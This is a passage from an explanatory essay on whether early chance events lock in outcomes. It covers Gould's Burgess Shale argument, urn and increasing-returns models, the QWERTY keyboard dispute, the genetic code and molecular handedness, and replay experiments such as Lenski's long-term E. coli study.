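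In this model, the trap is temporary. A later mutation may free one of the four rear pairs to do the gathering alone, and the lineage then also reaches 0.455, but with three independently evolving sets of legs where the direct route needed two. Both lineages end up equally fit, but the one that took the worse early turn has the more complex body, so ranking the two animals by complexity would wrongly put it ahead.

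Butterworth and colleagues call this phase the driven mode, because each increase in complexity gives access to higher fitness. Once a lineage reaches the best possible fitness, it enters the entropic mode. Further mutations can free more legs to vary, and there are more ways to be a complex animal with that fitness than a simple one, so complexity tends to drift upwards. Selection prevents it from falling below the minimum needed for the best fitness. This second phase resembles a bounded random walk in which selection, rather than the origin of life, sets the lower limit.

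The model assumes that added complexity carries no penalty and that freeing a pair of legs has no side effects. Such changes may be harmful in real development, which could leave some lineages stuck at 0.357. Even so, the model shows why we cannot tell from a rise in complexity whether selection favoured it, and why two lineages can converge in performance while their anatomy still depends on an early accident.

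### Whether the Burgess Shale was a lottery

Gould thought that belief in progress had also distorted the reading of the Burgess Shale. Charles Walcott, who discovered the fossils, placed them in living groups, such as jellyfish and crustaceans. A reviewer of Gould's work in The New York Review of Books agreed that this was a mistake and reported Gould's explanation that Walcott expected evolution to proceed from simple beginnings to a complex end. When Harry Whittington and his students, including Conway Morris, re-examined the animals decades later, many seemed to fit no known group.

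Gould therefore turned the cone upside down. In his version, animals reached their greatest disparity, or variety of body designs, early on. Extinction then removed most of the designs, and later life produced many more species within the few that were left. This claim is separate from his claim that the survivors survived by luck, and most replies to Gould concern disparity.

In 1992 Derek Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills tested Gould's claim that disparity has shrunk since the Cambrian by comparing the anatomy of Cambrian arthropods with that of living ones. Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans, supplied many of Gould's strangest examples. The Cambrian arthropods were about as varied as those alive today, which undermines Gould's claim, at least for arthropods. But this doesn't restore the cone, because if arthropods were already this varied half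 a billion years ago, their range of designs hasn't widened steadily since.

Other researchers placed many of the "weird wonders" in or near known animal groups. The best known is *Hallucigenia*, which Gould described as walking on seven pairs of stiff spines, with a row of soft tubes along its back. In a 2018 letter to the London Review of Books, Rory Allen pointed out that this reconstruction was upside down. The spines were on the animal's back, probably for defence, and the tubes were its legs. Specialists now regard it as a relative of velvet worms, soft-bodied animals related to arthropods. They place *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a clawed trunk, on an extinct side branch near the base of the arthropods.

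These corrections suggest that Gould was misled by hindsight too. Biologists define the major groups by the features that living members share. An early animal with only some of those features looks like a failed experiment, even if it was a close cousin of a lineage that later succeeded. In the Cambrian it would not have stood out as the sole member of a separate major group, because those groups had hardly begun to diverge.

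But an animal can belong to a familiar group and still have died out through bad luck. Allen similarly argued that the correction to *Hallucigenia* removes some of Gould's evidence without showing that his conclusion was wrong. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), Conway Morris called Gould's emphasis on chance "trivial", as Foote reports, and relied mainly on convergence. His argument concerns what happens after an extinction, so it would stand even if chance alone had determined which animals died out.

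The evidence for the lottery is thin. Gould stressed that even a very knowledgeable observer in the Cambrian could not have picked the winners. That may be true, but the reason could be that the observer didn't know what was coming. Foote mentions research suggesting that mass extinctions favour quite different properties from those that help animals in ordinary times. Suppose an extinction spared animals that could live on little oxygen. The survivors would look arbitrary to anyone who judged them by their earlier success, yet the same extinction would spare the same animals in every replay. The fossils come from a single run, so they show which animals survived but not how often each would survive in replays.

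The same gap appears in *Full House*. Gould predicted that if life started again at the left wall, some organisms would become complex "almost every time", but that they would be wildly different in each run and hardly ever self-conscious. His argument about walls supports the first prediction. If the crowd of random walkers started again, their average after 10,000 steps would again be about 80, although a different walker would probably be in front. The second prediction also requires that nothing guides lineages towards similar forms once they have left the wall. If there are only a few good ways to be a large, complex animal, different lineages could take the lead in each run and still end up alike. The evidence from bacteria and backbones doesn't help settle whether this is so. Similarly, the fossil horses show that *Nannippus* lived almost long enough to replace *Equus* in the museum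 displays, but not how often it would do so if evolution were rerun.

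## Finding a mechanism that would make an early choice stick

Most early differences fade. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets eight heads, the surplus barely changes the overall share of heads after 10,000 tosses, because the early tosses have no effect on the later ones. Anyone who claims that an early choice settled a later outcome has to explain what kept that choice from being diluted. Economists have worked out the most detailed explanations, mostly for competing technologies, but some of the longest-lasting possible examples are in biology.

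### An urn in which early draws count most

The simplest model is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, and the chance of drawing red again is two in three.

The share of red balls eventually settles, as the share of heads does, but from this start it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100 per cent. One run may settle at 63 per cent red and another at 20 per cent, although both follow the same rules.

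Before the first draw, the final share has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.29. This falls to about 0.14 if the first 10 draws split evenly, and to about 0.05 if the first 100 do. A red ball on the first draw raises the expected final share of red from 0.50 to 0.67, but one more red after 100 evenly split draws raises it only to 0.505. Early draws therefore affect the final share most, and later draws cannot easily undo their effect.

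But neither colour ever disappears from the urn. In many real contests one option drives out the other completely, so describing them requires a different model.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur describes how an early choice can stick through increasing returns, where each adoption of an option makes the next more attractive. He begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. As more people choose one side, it becomes safer for the next driver to choose it too. Everyone will end up on the same side, but which side may depend on something as trivial as a dog running into the road.

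In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who naturally prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on how many people have already chosen each technology, written n_A and n_B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
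| Type R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds. An R adopter will give up A for B once

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r,

and an S adopter will give up B for A once A's lead passes the matching threshold, (b_S − a_S) / s.

Until A's lead crosses one of those thresholds, it follows a random walk, going up by one whenever an R arrives and down by one whenever an S arrives. Once it crosses a threshold, both types choose whichever technology is ahead, so that technology's lead can only grow. Arthur calls the thresholds absorbing barriers. If returns diminish, as they do for hydroelectric dams because the best sites are used first, the barriers reflect the walk instead. Both types then choose whichever technology is behind, and the two technologies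 end up with half the market each.

Suppose that each earlier adoption adds £10 to a technology's value, and that every adopter initially values their favourite £95 more than the alternative. Adopters will switch to the alternative once it leads by 10 adoptions, because that lead adds £100 to its value, whereas a lead of 9 adds only £90. Once either technology leads by 10, everyone chooses it and the market is locked in. This takes 100 adoptions on average, and each technology wins half the time. The first adopter raises the chosen technology's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. Unlike in the urn model, later adopters have just as much influence, because each choice changes the chances by five percentage points until the market locks in, after which further choices have no effect on the outcome.

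If 55 per cent of adopters naturally prefer A, B still wins about 12 per cent of the time. That figure depends heavily on how strong the increasing returns are. If each adoption adds only £5, a technology needs a lead of 20 to lock in, and B's chance falls to about 2 per cent. Stronger increasing returns end the contest sooner, so the majority's preference has less time to affect the outcome.

Arthur drew four conclusions about markets like this. They are unpredictable, because an observer who knows everybody's preferences can foresee that one technology will take over but not which one. They are inflexible, because a small subsidy to the losing technology changes nobody's choice once the gap in payoffs has grown large enough. They are non-ergodic, meaning that the effects of the chance order in which people arrive do not average out over time, and the technology that takes over may be the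 worse one.

Arthur noted that the last of these has nothing to do with chance. Suppose all adopters are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, which is then worth 11 to the second, while B is still worth 4, so nobody ever tries B. After 20 adoptions A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 64 if everyone had chosen it. Every replay of this market ends the same way. A bad outcome is therefore not evidence that an accident decided it. Accidents can also decide between equally good outcomes, such as which side of the road people drive on.

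The model leaves out some ways a market could escape an early lead. Arthur's adopters cannot wait, and they do not try to guess what others will choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can sell B at a loss until it catches up. Arthur also accepted that both technologies may survive if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

### Why increasing returns are not enough

After Arthur, many social scientists treated increasing returns and path dependence as almost the same thing. The political scientist Scott Page used a series of modified urns to show that neither implies the other. In one urn from *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006), drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But if each pair is counted as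 one colour, the result is an ordinary Pólya urn, in which the final split between the pairs depends on early luck. Page compares the pairs to institutions that each create demand for the other.

In another of his urns, both colours have increasing returns, yet the outcome is certain. The urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's share from a third to two fifths. Drawing brown adds only brown balls, and the number added doubles each round. Someone eventually draws a brown ball, and from then on brown dominates the urn.

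Petrol, steam and electric cars all improved as more people bought them, but Page thinks petrol may have had a lasting advantage because drivers could carry it in a can to farms, where electricity didn't reach. He expects petrol to win almost every time, even in a million reruns. Arthur had used the same contest as an example of an accident. On his account, petrol gained a small, temporary lead over steam between 1896 and 1898 that steam could not overcome, although steam might have been as good or better with equal development. Page's argument explains well why petrol beat electric cars, but it is weaker for steam cars, which also burned liquid fuel that a driver could carry.

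Page also distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long run. The California gold strike influenced which parts of the American West filled up first, but settlers would probably have reached California anyway. By the ergodic theorem, a process has the same long-run pattern of outcomes wherever it starts if it has a finite number of possible states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other by some route, however unlikely. Anyone who says that an early choice had a permanent effect must therefore hold that one of these conditions fails. A temporary effect may still matter, since it could outlast any period people care about.

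Page uses the term "path dependence" more strictly than most writers, reserving it for processes in which the order of events matters. A Pólya urn meets the broader definition, which requires only that the outcome depend on earlier events. It doesn't meet Page's, because drawing three reds and then a blue leaves the urn in the same state as drawing a blue and then three reds.

Page's most useful point is that growing popularity locks in a choice only if it also harms the rivals, for instance because money, space or time is limited. Video recorders and typewriters each become more valuable as more people own them, but a household can have both, so the success of one doesn't harm the other. In his simplest keyboard model, buying one layout makes it more attractive to others but doesn't affect its competitor, and everybody eventually buys both.

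### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years improving a typewriter whose typebars jammed if neighbouring bars rose in quick succession. The bars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see them, so a jam could go unnoticed for a whole string of letters. Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them until jams became rarer. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873.

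QWERTY's early success was precarious. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competing typewriters then appeared that had no typebars and so did not need QWERTY. Some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had the letters to spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

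David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its pioneers adapted to Remington's machines. Employers had more reason to buy a typewriter if many typists knew its layout, and typists had more reason to learn a layout if many employers used it. Changing the keys was getting cheaper for manufacturers, while retraining typists was getting more expensive as their numbers grew, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

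David not only described how an early lead could persist but also called QWERTY "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1936 and wartime trials in which the US Navy reportedly recovered the cost of retraining typists on it within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis went looking for those trials. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and they retold the story in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They found a copy of the Navy report held by an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. In the trial, 14 typists spent 83 hours learning Dvorak, and their average speed rose by 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent, from 29 words a minute.

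The comparison was badly flawed. The Dvorak group typed slowly at first but had above-average dexterity, so they would probably have improved a good deal on any keyboard. The report gave no such information about the QWERTY group. It also measured the two groups' gains differently, comparing the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and seems to have run the experiment himself.

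A better-controlled trial gave the opposite result. In the 1950s Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for US federal agencies. Training four hours a day, they took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. Strong then gave further training to them and to ten matched QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY group improved faster. With ten people in each group, the result is far from conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the Navy's.

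Other studies suggest that Dvorak has a small advantage. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cited ergonomic estimates of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, which they regarded as no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replied that even a margin of that size should normally help a product win in a competitive market, unless something blocks it.

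The two sides are partly talking about different people, experienced typists and beginners. Suppose that Dvorak is 4 per cent faster and that a trained typist needs 100 hours to regain their old speed. Work that took an hour on QWERTY then takes a little over two minutes less, so the typist must do about 2,600 hours' worth of that work to recover the 100 hours. At two hours a day for 250 days a year, that takes more than five years, and many experienced typists would be right not to switch. A beginner, however, has nothing to unlearn and would gain from the first day if every desk had a Dvorak keyboard. If there is a lock-in, it acts on beginners, who learn QWERTY because they will find it at work.

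QWERTY was also less of an accident than David's account suggests. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) examined how the keys connected to the circle of typebars in early machines and found that letters with adjacent bars, such as F and V, rarely appear together in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which is about 145,000 words long, only 146 letter pairs would have risked a jam, compared with 2,358 under Dvorak's layout. Kay had earlier titled a paper "Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins".

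That title goes too far if it refers to the exact layout. Galbraith and Kay mention other arrangements, such as one with V and J swapped, that might have prevented jams equally well. Once Sholes had chosen his mechanism, he was likely to end up with a layout that kept common letter pairs apart, but much less likely to end up with this exact order of letters.

Galbraith and Kay also deny that QWERTY's survival is a case of path dependence. They point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software, yet hardly anyone does, and that QWERTY lets typists alternate hands on many common letter sequences. But typists who switch would still have to learn the new layout, and the comparison of hand use covered only the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triplets. A good original reason for the layout doesn't count against path dependence either. Arthur thought that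 the most common real cases begin with a sensible choice that outlives the conditions that made it sensible. Typewriters with visible printing replaced Sholes's design in the early twentieth century but kept the QWERTY layout.

Liebowitz and Margolis raise a stronger objection, which is that QWERTY did face competition. Newspapers of 1888 and 1889 reported many typing contests, and Thomas Osborne reached 126 words a minute on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. So QWERTY did not win merely because nobody had tried anything else, but the contests don't show that it was the best layout, because their results also depended on the typists' skill and their machines.

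### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of this argument is about whether markets make mistakes, which is a separate question from whether an early event decided the outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but leaves nobody worse off, as when one of two equally good video formats happens to win. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people had the information to recognise a better outcome and a feasible way to achieve it, but it did not happen.

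They argue that the first two kinds are common and pose no problem for standard economics, and that writers often use examples of them to make the third seem plausible. The criticism applies to David, because his history of the 1890s supports a first- or second-degree claim, while his ten-day figure implies a third-degree one.

Liebowitz and Margolis's own standard is very hard to meet, however. If millions of people would gain from changing together but cannot organise it, they count the difficulty of organising against the change. When that difficulty outweighs the benefit, they conclude that no feasible improvement existed. This may be the right way to decide whether a government should intervene, but it doesn't settle whether a fork mattered, because a choice that is too hard to reverse is what people mean by lock-in.

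To show that a lock-in was costly, an investigator would need trials run by someone with no stake in the result, with equal training for both groups and enough people to detect a difference of a few per cent. The gain would also have to exceed the full cost of changing, including the cost of using both systems during the transition. The best evidence would come from a place that changed and could compare its results with its neighbours'. Turkey adopted a national keyboard layout in 1955, but it was designed for Turkish, so its typists' results would be of little help in judging whether Dvorak beats QWERTY in English. QWERTY is so far a plausible example of an early lead that lasted, but the evidence that keeping it was an expensive mistake is weak.

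### The genetic code as a frozen accident

The genetic code is a much older candidate for lock-in. Cells make proteins by reading genes three letters at a time. Of the 64 possible three-letter words, or codons, 61 each stand for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the other three mark the end of a protein. Nearly all living things use the same code. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that it might be a "frozen accident". The early assignments could have been largely a matter of chance, but once organisms relied on many proteins, changing the meaning of one codon would have altered most of those proteins at once and would almost certainly have been fatal.

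If Crick was right about why the code froze, it should be easier to change where fewer proteins depend on it, and it is. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply cells with energy, have their own small genomes. The human mitochondrial genome encodes 13 proteins, and in it one of the usual stop codons instead codes for the amino acid tryptophan. Biologists have found more than twenty variants of the standard code, many of them in mitochondria.

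The "accident" is more doubtful. Errors in copying or reading a gene often change a single letter, and in the standard code such an error tends to substitute a chemically similar amino acid. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million random alternatives that grouped the codons the same way but assigned the amino acids differently. When they allowed for the kinds of errors cells make most often, only one of the million did better.

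That result makes pure chance very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the code was inevitable. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign 20 amino acids to the 20 groups of codons, so even if only one in a million is better than the standard code, that is still roughly two trillion codes. In 2007 Artem Novozhilov, Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin treated possible codes as an adaptive landscape and found the standard code only about halfway up its nearest peak, as one would expect if selection had been improving the code when it froze. Some of the error tolerance may also be a by-product of history. If new amino acids took over codons from chemically related older ones, similar amino acids would have ended up with similar codons without any selection for tolerance.

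Biologists have also started to undo the freezing. In 2019 Jason Chin's group in Cambridge built a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* with a synthetic genome that used only 61 of the 64 codons. The group had replaced more than 18,000 codons with others of the same meaning. In 2025 it reported a strain that uses 57, which took more than 100,000 replacements and grows about four times more slowly than its ancestor. Researchers at Harvard made two of the freed codons in the 61-codon strain encode leucine instead of serine. The resulting bacteria resisted the viruses the researchers tested, because viruses depend on their host to read their genes using the standard code.

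So an organism can live with a different code, but natural selection could not easily have made the change. The engineers had to remove a codon from the whole genome before they could safely change what it meant, and the early steps brought the bacteria no benefit. This prevents a change made through small steps that must each be beneficial, but engineers can still make it because they can plan thousands of changes and keep a sickly strain alive in the meantime.

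### Why life uses one hand

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. Ordinary chemistry produces both forms in equal amounts.

The physicist Charles Frank showed in 1953 how a tiny imbalance could take over. Suppose that each form helps to make more of itself at a rate a, and that the two forms destroy each other at a rate b when they meet. If L and D are the amounts of the two forms,

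dL/dt = aL − bLD and dD/dt = aD − bLD.

Dividing the first equation by L and the second by D, and subtracting, gives the rate at which the ratio of the two forms changes:

d(ln(L/D))/dt = b(L − D).

If b is zero, the ratio never changes, however fast both forms multiply, but if b is above zero, whichever form is ahead pulls further ahead. Frank's equations therefore illustrate Page's point about rivals. Self-reinforcement alone preserves the early imbalance, and a slight lead becomes a monopoly only if each form also harms the other. In 1995 the chemist Kenso Soai and his colleagues reported a real reaction that amplifies a small excess of one form in a similar way, though not under conditions like those of the early Earth.

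Life could probably have used right-handed amino acids instead of left-handed ones. In 1992 chemists led by Stephen Kent made a mirror-image version of an enzyme from HIV, and it cut mirror-image targets just as the natural enzyme cuts natural ones. The choice was therefore arbitrary in the sense that neither option was better, but it may not have been random. Some amino acids in the Murchison meteorite, which fell in Australia in 1969, have an excess of the left-handed form. If material like that determined the choice, replays from the same start might nearly always produce left-handed proteins.

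### How to test a proposed lock

The keyboard and the genetic code have both lasted because there are obstacles to changing them, but the obstacles are very different. A typist would need perhaps 100 hours of practice to switch keyboards, while changing a bacterium's genetic code would disrupt thousands of its genes. Anyone who claims that an early choice is locked in should be able to say what the obstacle to switching is and roughly how large it is. If the explanation is that people are used to the current option, it should include an estimate of what getting used to another would take.

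Whether an early choice sticks also depends on who would pay to change it. In 1886 the railways of the American South, whose rails were further apart than those in the North, moved one rail on some 11,500 miles of track within about two days. The same companies owned the track, paid for the work, and gained from exchanging trains with the North. Typists, by contrast, would each have to pay for retraining and would gain little unless employers changed their machines too. When the costs and benefits fall on different people, an early choice can stick even though changing it would benefit the group as a whole.

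An authority can overcome this kind of lock-in. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, and in a 1955 referendum more than four fifths of voters chose to keep doing so. The government switched sides anyway, on a single morning in September, after years of preparing roads and junctions. In Arthur's model, a small subsidy cannot free a locked-in market, but a change that everyone must make at the same moment can. An authority can also maintain lock-in by punishing people who try to leave.

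How long similar lock-ins lasted is a useful check on claims about how long a new one will last. VHS, like QWERTY, became more useful as more people adopted it, because shops stocked more films for it. It still lost its market within about a decade of the DVD's arrival in the late 1990s. Households could switch gradually, since they could buy a DVD player and keep the old recorder for their tapes. Typists can't add a new keyboard layout to the old one as easily, because they have to use the same fingers for both.

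## Running evolution again in the laboratory

Biologists can rerun a small piece of evolution many times and count how often each outcome appears. They use bacteria, which go through several generations a day and can be frozen, thawed years later and left to evolve again. They can't do the same for half a billion years of animal evolution, and on that scale Gould was right when he wrote in *Wonderful Life* that "we can't possibly perform the experiment" of replaying life's tape.

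### Parallel replays, restarts and different histories

Blount and colleagues describe three designs for such experiments. The simplest is the parallel replay, in which several populations start from the same ancestor and evolve under the same conditions. Only chance events can make the populations differ, so this design tests for what Beatty calls unpredictability.

In an analytic replay, researchers start with a population that has already evolved something unusual, thaw samples from several points in its past, and restart each sample many times. If restarts from a late sample produce the unusual result more often than restarts from an early one, something that happened between the two samples raised the odds. This tests for causal dependence, Beatty's other sense of contingency. Blount and colleagues think this kind of replay comes closest to Gould's thought experiment.

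A historical difference experiment also tests for causal dependence, but with populations that have different pasts. The populations first evolve separately, sometimes in different environments, and then researchers move them all to the same new environment. If they become alike there, the new conditions have overridden their histories.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest-running parallel replay is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE). According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, the biologist Richard Lenski began it on 24 February 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold by the next day, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations the researchers freeze living samples.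 Each population grew from one cell and had no genetic variation at the outset, so every genetic difference comes from mutations that arose during the experiment.

The experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan State University in 2025. According to the LTEE's *Return of the coli*, the count was 82,000 generations when the transfers resumed on 10 September 2025. The laboratory has since frozen samples at 82,500. If nobody has interrupted the transfers, the count had reached about 85,000 by early December 2026. According to the Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*, one population, Ara-3, is 2,500 generations behind most of the others because of past contamination.

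The 12 populations have changed in much the same way in their own flasks. Researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestor. All the populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly, and by 60,000 generations their fitness was similar, though not identical. All 12 also have larger cells than the ancestor. Lenski had expected smaller cells, because a small cell has more surface relative to its volume for absorbing scarce food. Evolution can evidently repeat itself reliably even when an expert predicted the opposite result.

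The genetic changes are less alike the more closely one looks. The LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution* lists three genes in which mutations had taken over all 12 populations, but the exact mutations differed in almost every case. Identical changes do arise, especially early on. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports 129 genome positions where mutations appeared in at least two populations, based on data from the first 2,000 generations. The mutations eventually took over at only one of those positions, in four populations, and the rest lost out to competitors.

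Two populations can also reach the same result through different genes. After 20,000 generations, two of the 12 populations had changed the activity of so many genes in the same way that they resembled each other more than either resembled the ancestor. In one, a mutation in the gene *spoT* caused much of the change. The other had no *spoT* mutation, although eight of the 12 populations did, so a different mutation must have had a similar effect.

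The populations differ most in conditions they did not evolve in. After 2,000 generations of adapting to glucose, they varied at least ten times as much in their performance on maltose as on glucose, even though maltose is just two linked glucose molecules. Some later lost the ability to grow on maltose, through mutations that also made them resistant to phage lambda, a virus they had never encountered.

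Fitness in the home flask is the measure most favourable to Conway Morris's view, because selection acts on it directly and many different mutations can raise it. A follower of Gould could point out that no two of the same 12 populations carry the same set of mutations.

### How one population came to feed on citrate

In January 2003 Tim Cooper, a researcher in Lenski's laboratory, noticed that the Ara-3 flask was much cloudier than the other 11, as Blount recounts in American Scientist. The bacteria in it had begun to feed on citrate, which had been in the broth from the start because it helps bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* can feed on citrate without oxygen but normally cannot when oxygen is present, and biologists have used this inability to help define the species. The new ability appeared after more than 31,000 generations and allowed the population to grow several times larger. None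 of the other 11 populations had acquired it by 65,000 generations.

There were two plausible explanations for why such a useful ability was so rare. It might have required one extremely improbable mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that spread for other reasons and happened to make the final step possible. Restarting the population from old and recent samples could distinguish between these explanations. If the ability needed only one rare mutation, both sets of samples should acquire it about equally often.

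Blount and his colleagues replayed evolution thousands of times, starting from clones taken at 16 points in the population's history. Only clones from generation 20,000 or later ever evolved to use citrate, and most clones from those generations did not. Some necessary change had apparently happened by then, long before any difference was visible in the flask.

In 2012 Blount and others identified the final step. A stretch of DNA had been copied, placing a gene for bringing citrate into the cell beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. This raised a new problem, because the same kind of copying could also have happened in the ancestor. Later work, which Blount and colleagues review, tested how much the ability to use citrate would have helped the bacteria at different times.

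Using citrate would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but the population was then rapidly acquiring mutations that greatly improved its growth on glucose. A slight benefit is of little use against such competition. Suppose citrate use raises growth by 1 per cent per generation and a rival mutation raises it by 10 per cent. After 100 generations, the ratio of citrate users to rivals has fallen by a factor of about 5,000. Eventually, none of the remaining citrate users will be among the cells transferred.

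As the bacteria became better adapted to glucose, using citrate became harmful. Between about 10,000 and 29,000 generations, they accumulated further mutations, some of which seem to have helped them feed on acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism. With those mutations in place, using citrate was slightly beneficial again. By then, large improvements in glucose use were no longer sweeping through the population, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) describes how the cells initially struggled to make their building blocks from citrate. Further mutations then made using it highly beneficial.

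The citrate case is strong evidence that the route a population takes can change its prospects even when its environment stays the same. The population needed the right genetic background at a time when competition had eased, so one lucky mutation at a single fork would not have been enough.

It is less clear how long the other 11 populations will remain without the ability. Someone who shares Conway Morris's outlook could say that they only need more time, and 65,000 generations without success don't rule that out. The result also depends on conditions. Blount and colleagues mention another study in which researchers obtained new citrate users through prolonged and intense selection for that ability. The outcome is therefore more contingent when bacteria compete mainly for glucose than when citrate is nearly their only food.

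### Dividing the result into adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues used the LTEE's bacteria to measure how much a population's past affects its evolution. They took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone, 36 in all, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations in broth with maltose instead of glucose. Having several populations from each clone let the researchers separate the effects of adaptation (the change in the overall average), chance (the variation among populations from the same clone) and history (the variation among clones).

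A smaller example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. A fitness of 1 is that of a common reference strain.

| Founding clone | Fitness on maltose at the start | Fitness of its three populations at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.17, 1.20, 1.23 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.19, 1.22, 1.25 | 1.22 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.21, 1.24, 1.27 | 1.24 |

The overall average rises from 0.90 to 1.22, so adaptation contributes 0.32. The standard deviation among populations from the same clone is 0.03, which is the contribution of chance. (In a real experiment, some of this would be measurement error, which researchers estimate by repeating each measurement.)

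The three clones started with a standard deviation of 0.20, and their averages at the end have one of 0.02. Even that overstates the remaining effect of history, because averages of only three populations would differ a little by luck. The correction subtracts the share due to chance:

history² = 0.02² − 0.03² / 3 = 0.0001,

so history contributes 0.01 at the end, a twentieth of what it contributed at the start.

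Suppose instead that every clone had improved by 0.32, to final averages of 1.02, 1.22 and 1.42. Adaptation would be just as large, but history would still contribute about 0.20. Populations can all improve by the same amount without becoming more alike, so evidence that they all adapted does not show that they converged.

Travisano's clones differed greatly in fitness when they first encountered maltose, but after 1,000 generations their populations had mostly converged. Cell size is only weakly related to fitness, so selection removed less of the variation that history and chance had produced in it.

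These contributions depend on which clones the researchers choose. If Travisano's team had added a clone from a distant relative of *E. coli*, history would probably have contributed more. The boundary between chance and history also depends on when the experiment starts. All 12 clones had the same ancestor, so the differences that counted as history in the maltose experiment had arisen by chance during the 2,000 generations before it.

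### What 51 studies have in common

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, including bacteria, viruses and yeast. Thirty-five used parallel replays, five used analytic replays and 14 used some version of the historical difference design; a few used more than one. They chose the studies for variety and did not combine the results statistically, so the survey is not an estimate of how often evolution repeats itself.

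In most parallel replays, populations under the same conditions adapted in broadly the same direction. As in the LTEE, they were usually more alike in fitness than in their other traits or their genes. There were exceptions. For instance, five populations of algae that evolved in air rich in carbon dioxide adapted in two very different ways.

Genetic differences between populations are not always large. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment with phage* (Regoes, 2026) reports on four isolated populations of a virus that infects bacteria. Over 412 generations, the populations came to have largely different mixes of genomes, but several complete genomes evolved independently in more than one population. Computer simulations showed that evolution without selection would not produce this much repetition. The repetition also caused a standard method for reconstructing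 a virus's history to wrongly indicate that viruses had migrated between the populations.

In one LTEE population, a lineage that eventually died out had at first been fitter than the lineage that replaced it. In an analytic replay, Robert Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from early clones of both and found that the eventual winners were more likely to acquire very beneficial mutations because of an interaction between mutations in two genes.

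In the historical difference experiments, populations usually converged in fitness but kept some genetic traces of their different pasts. However, two closely related virus strains differed lastingly in how far they could adapt, and *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to glucose at different rates. These studies suggest that the longer populations have been apart, and the more their past environments differed, the less able selection is to make them alike. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* reports that distant ancestry and recent adaptation both affect fitness, but only recent adaptation does so predictably.

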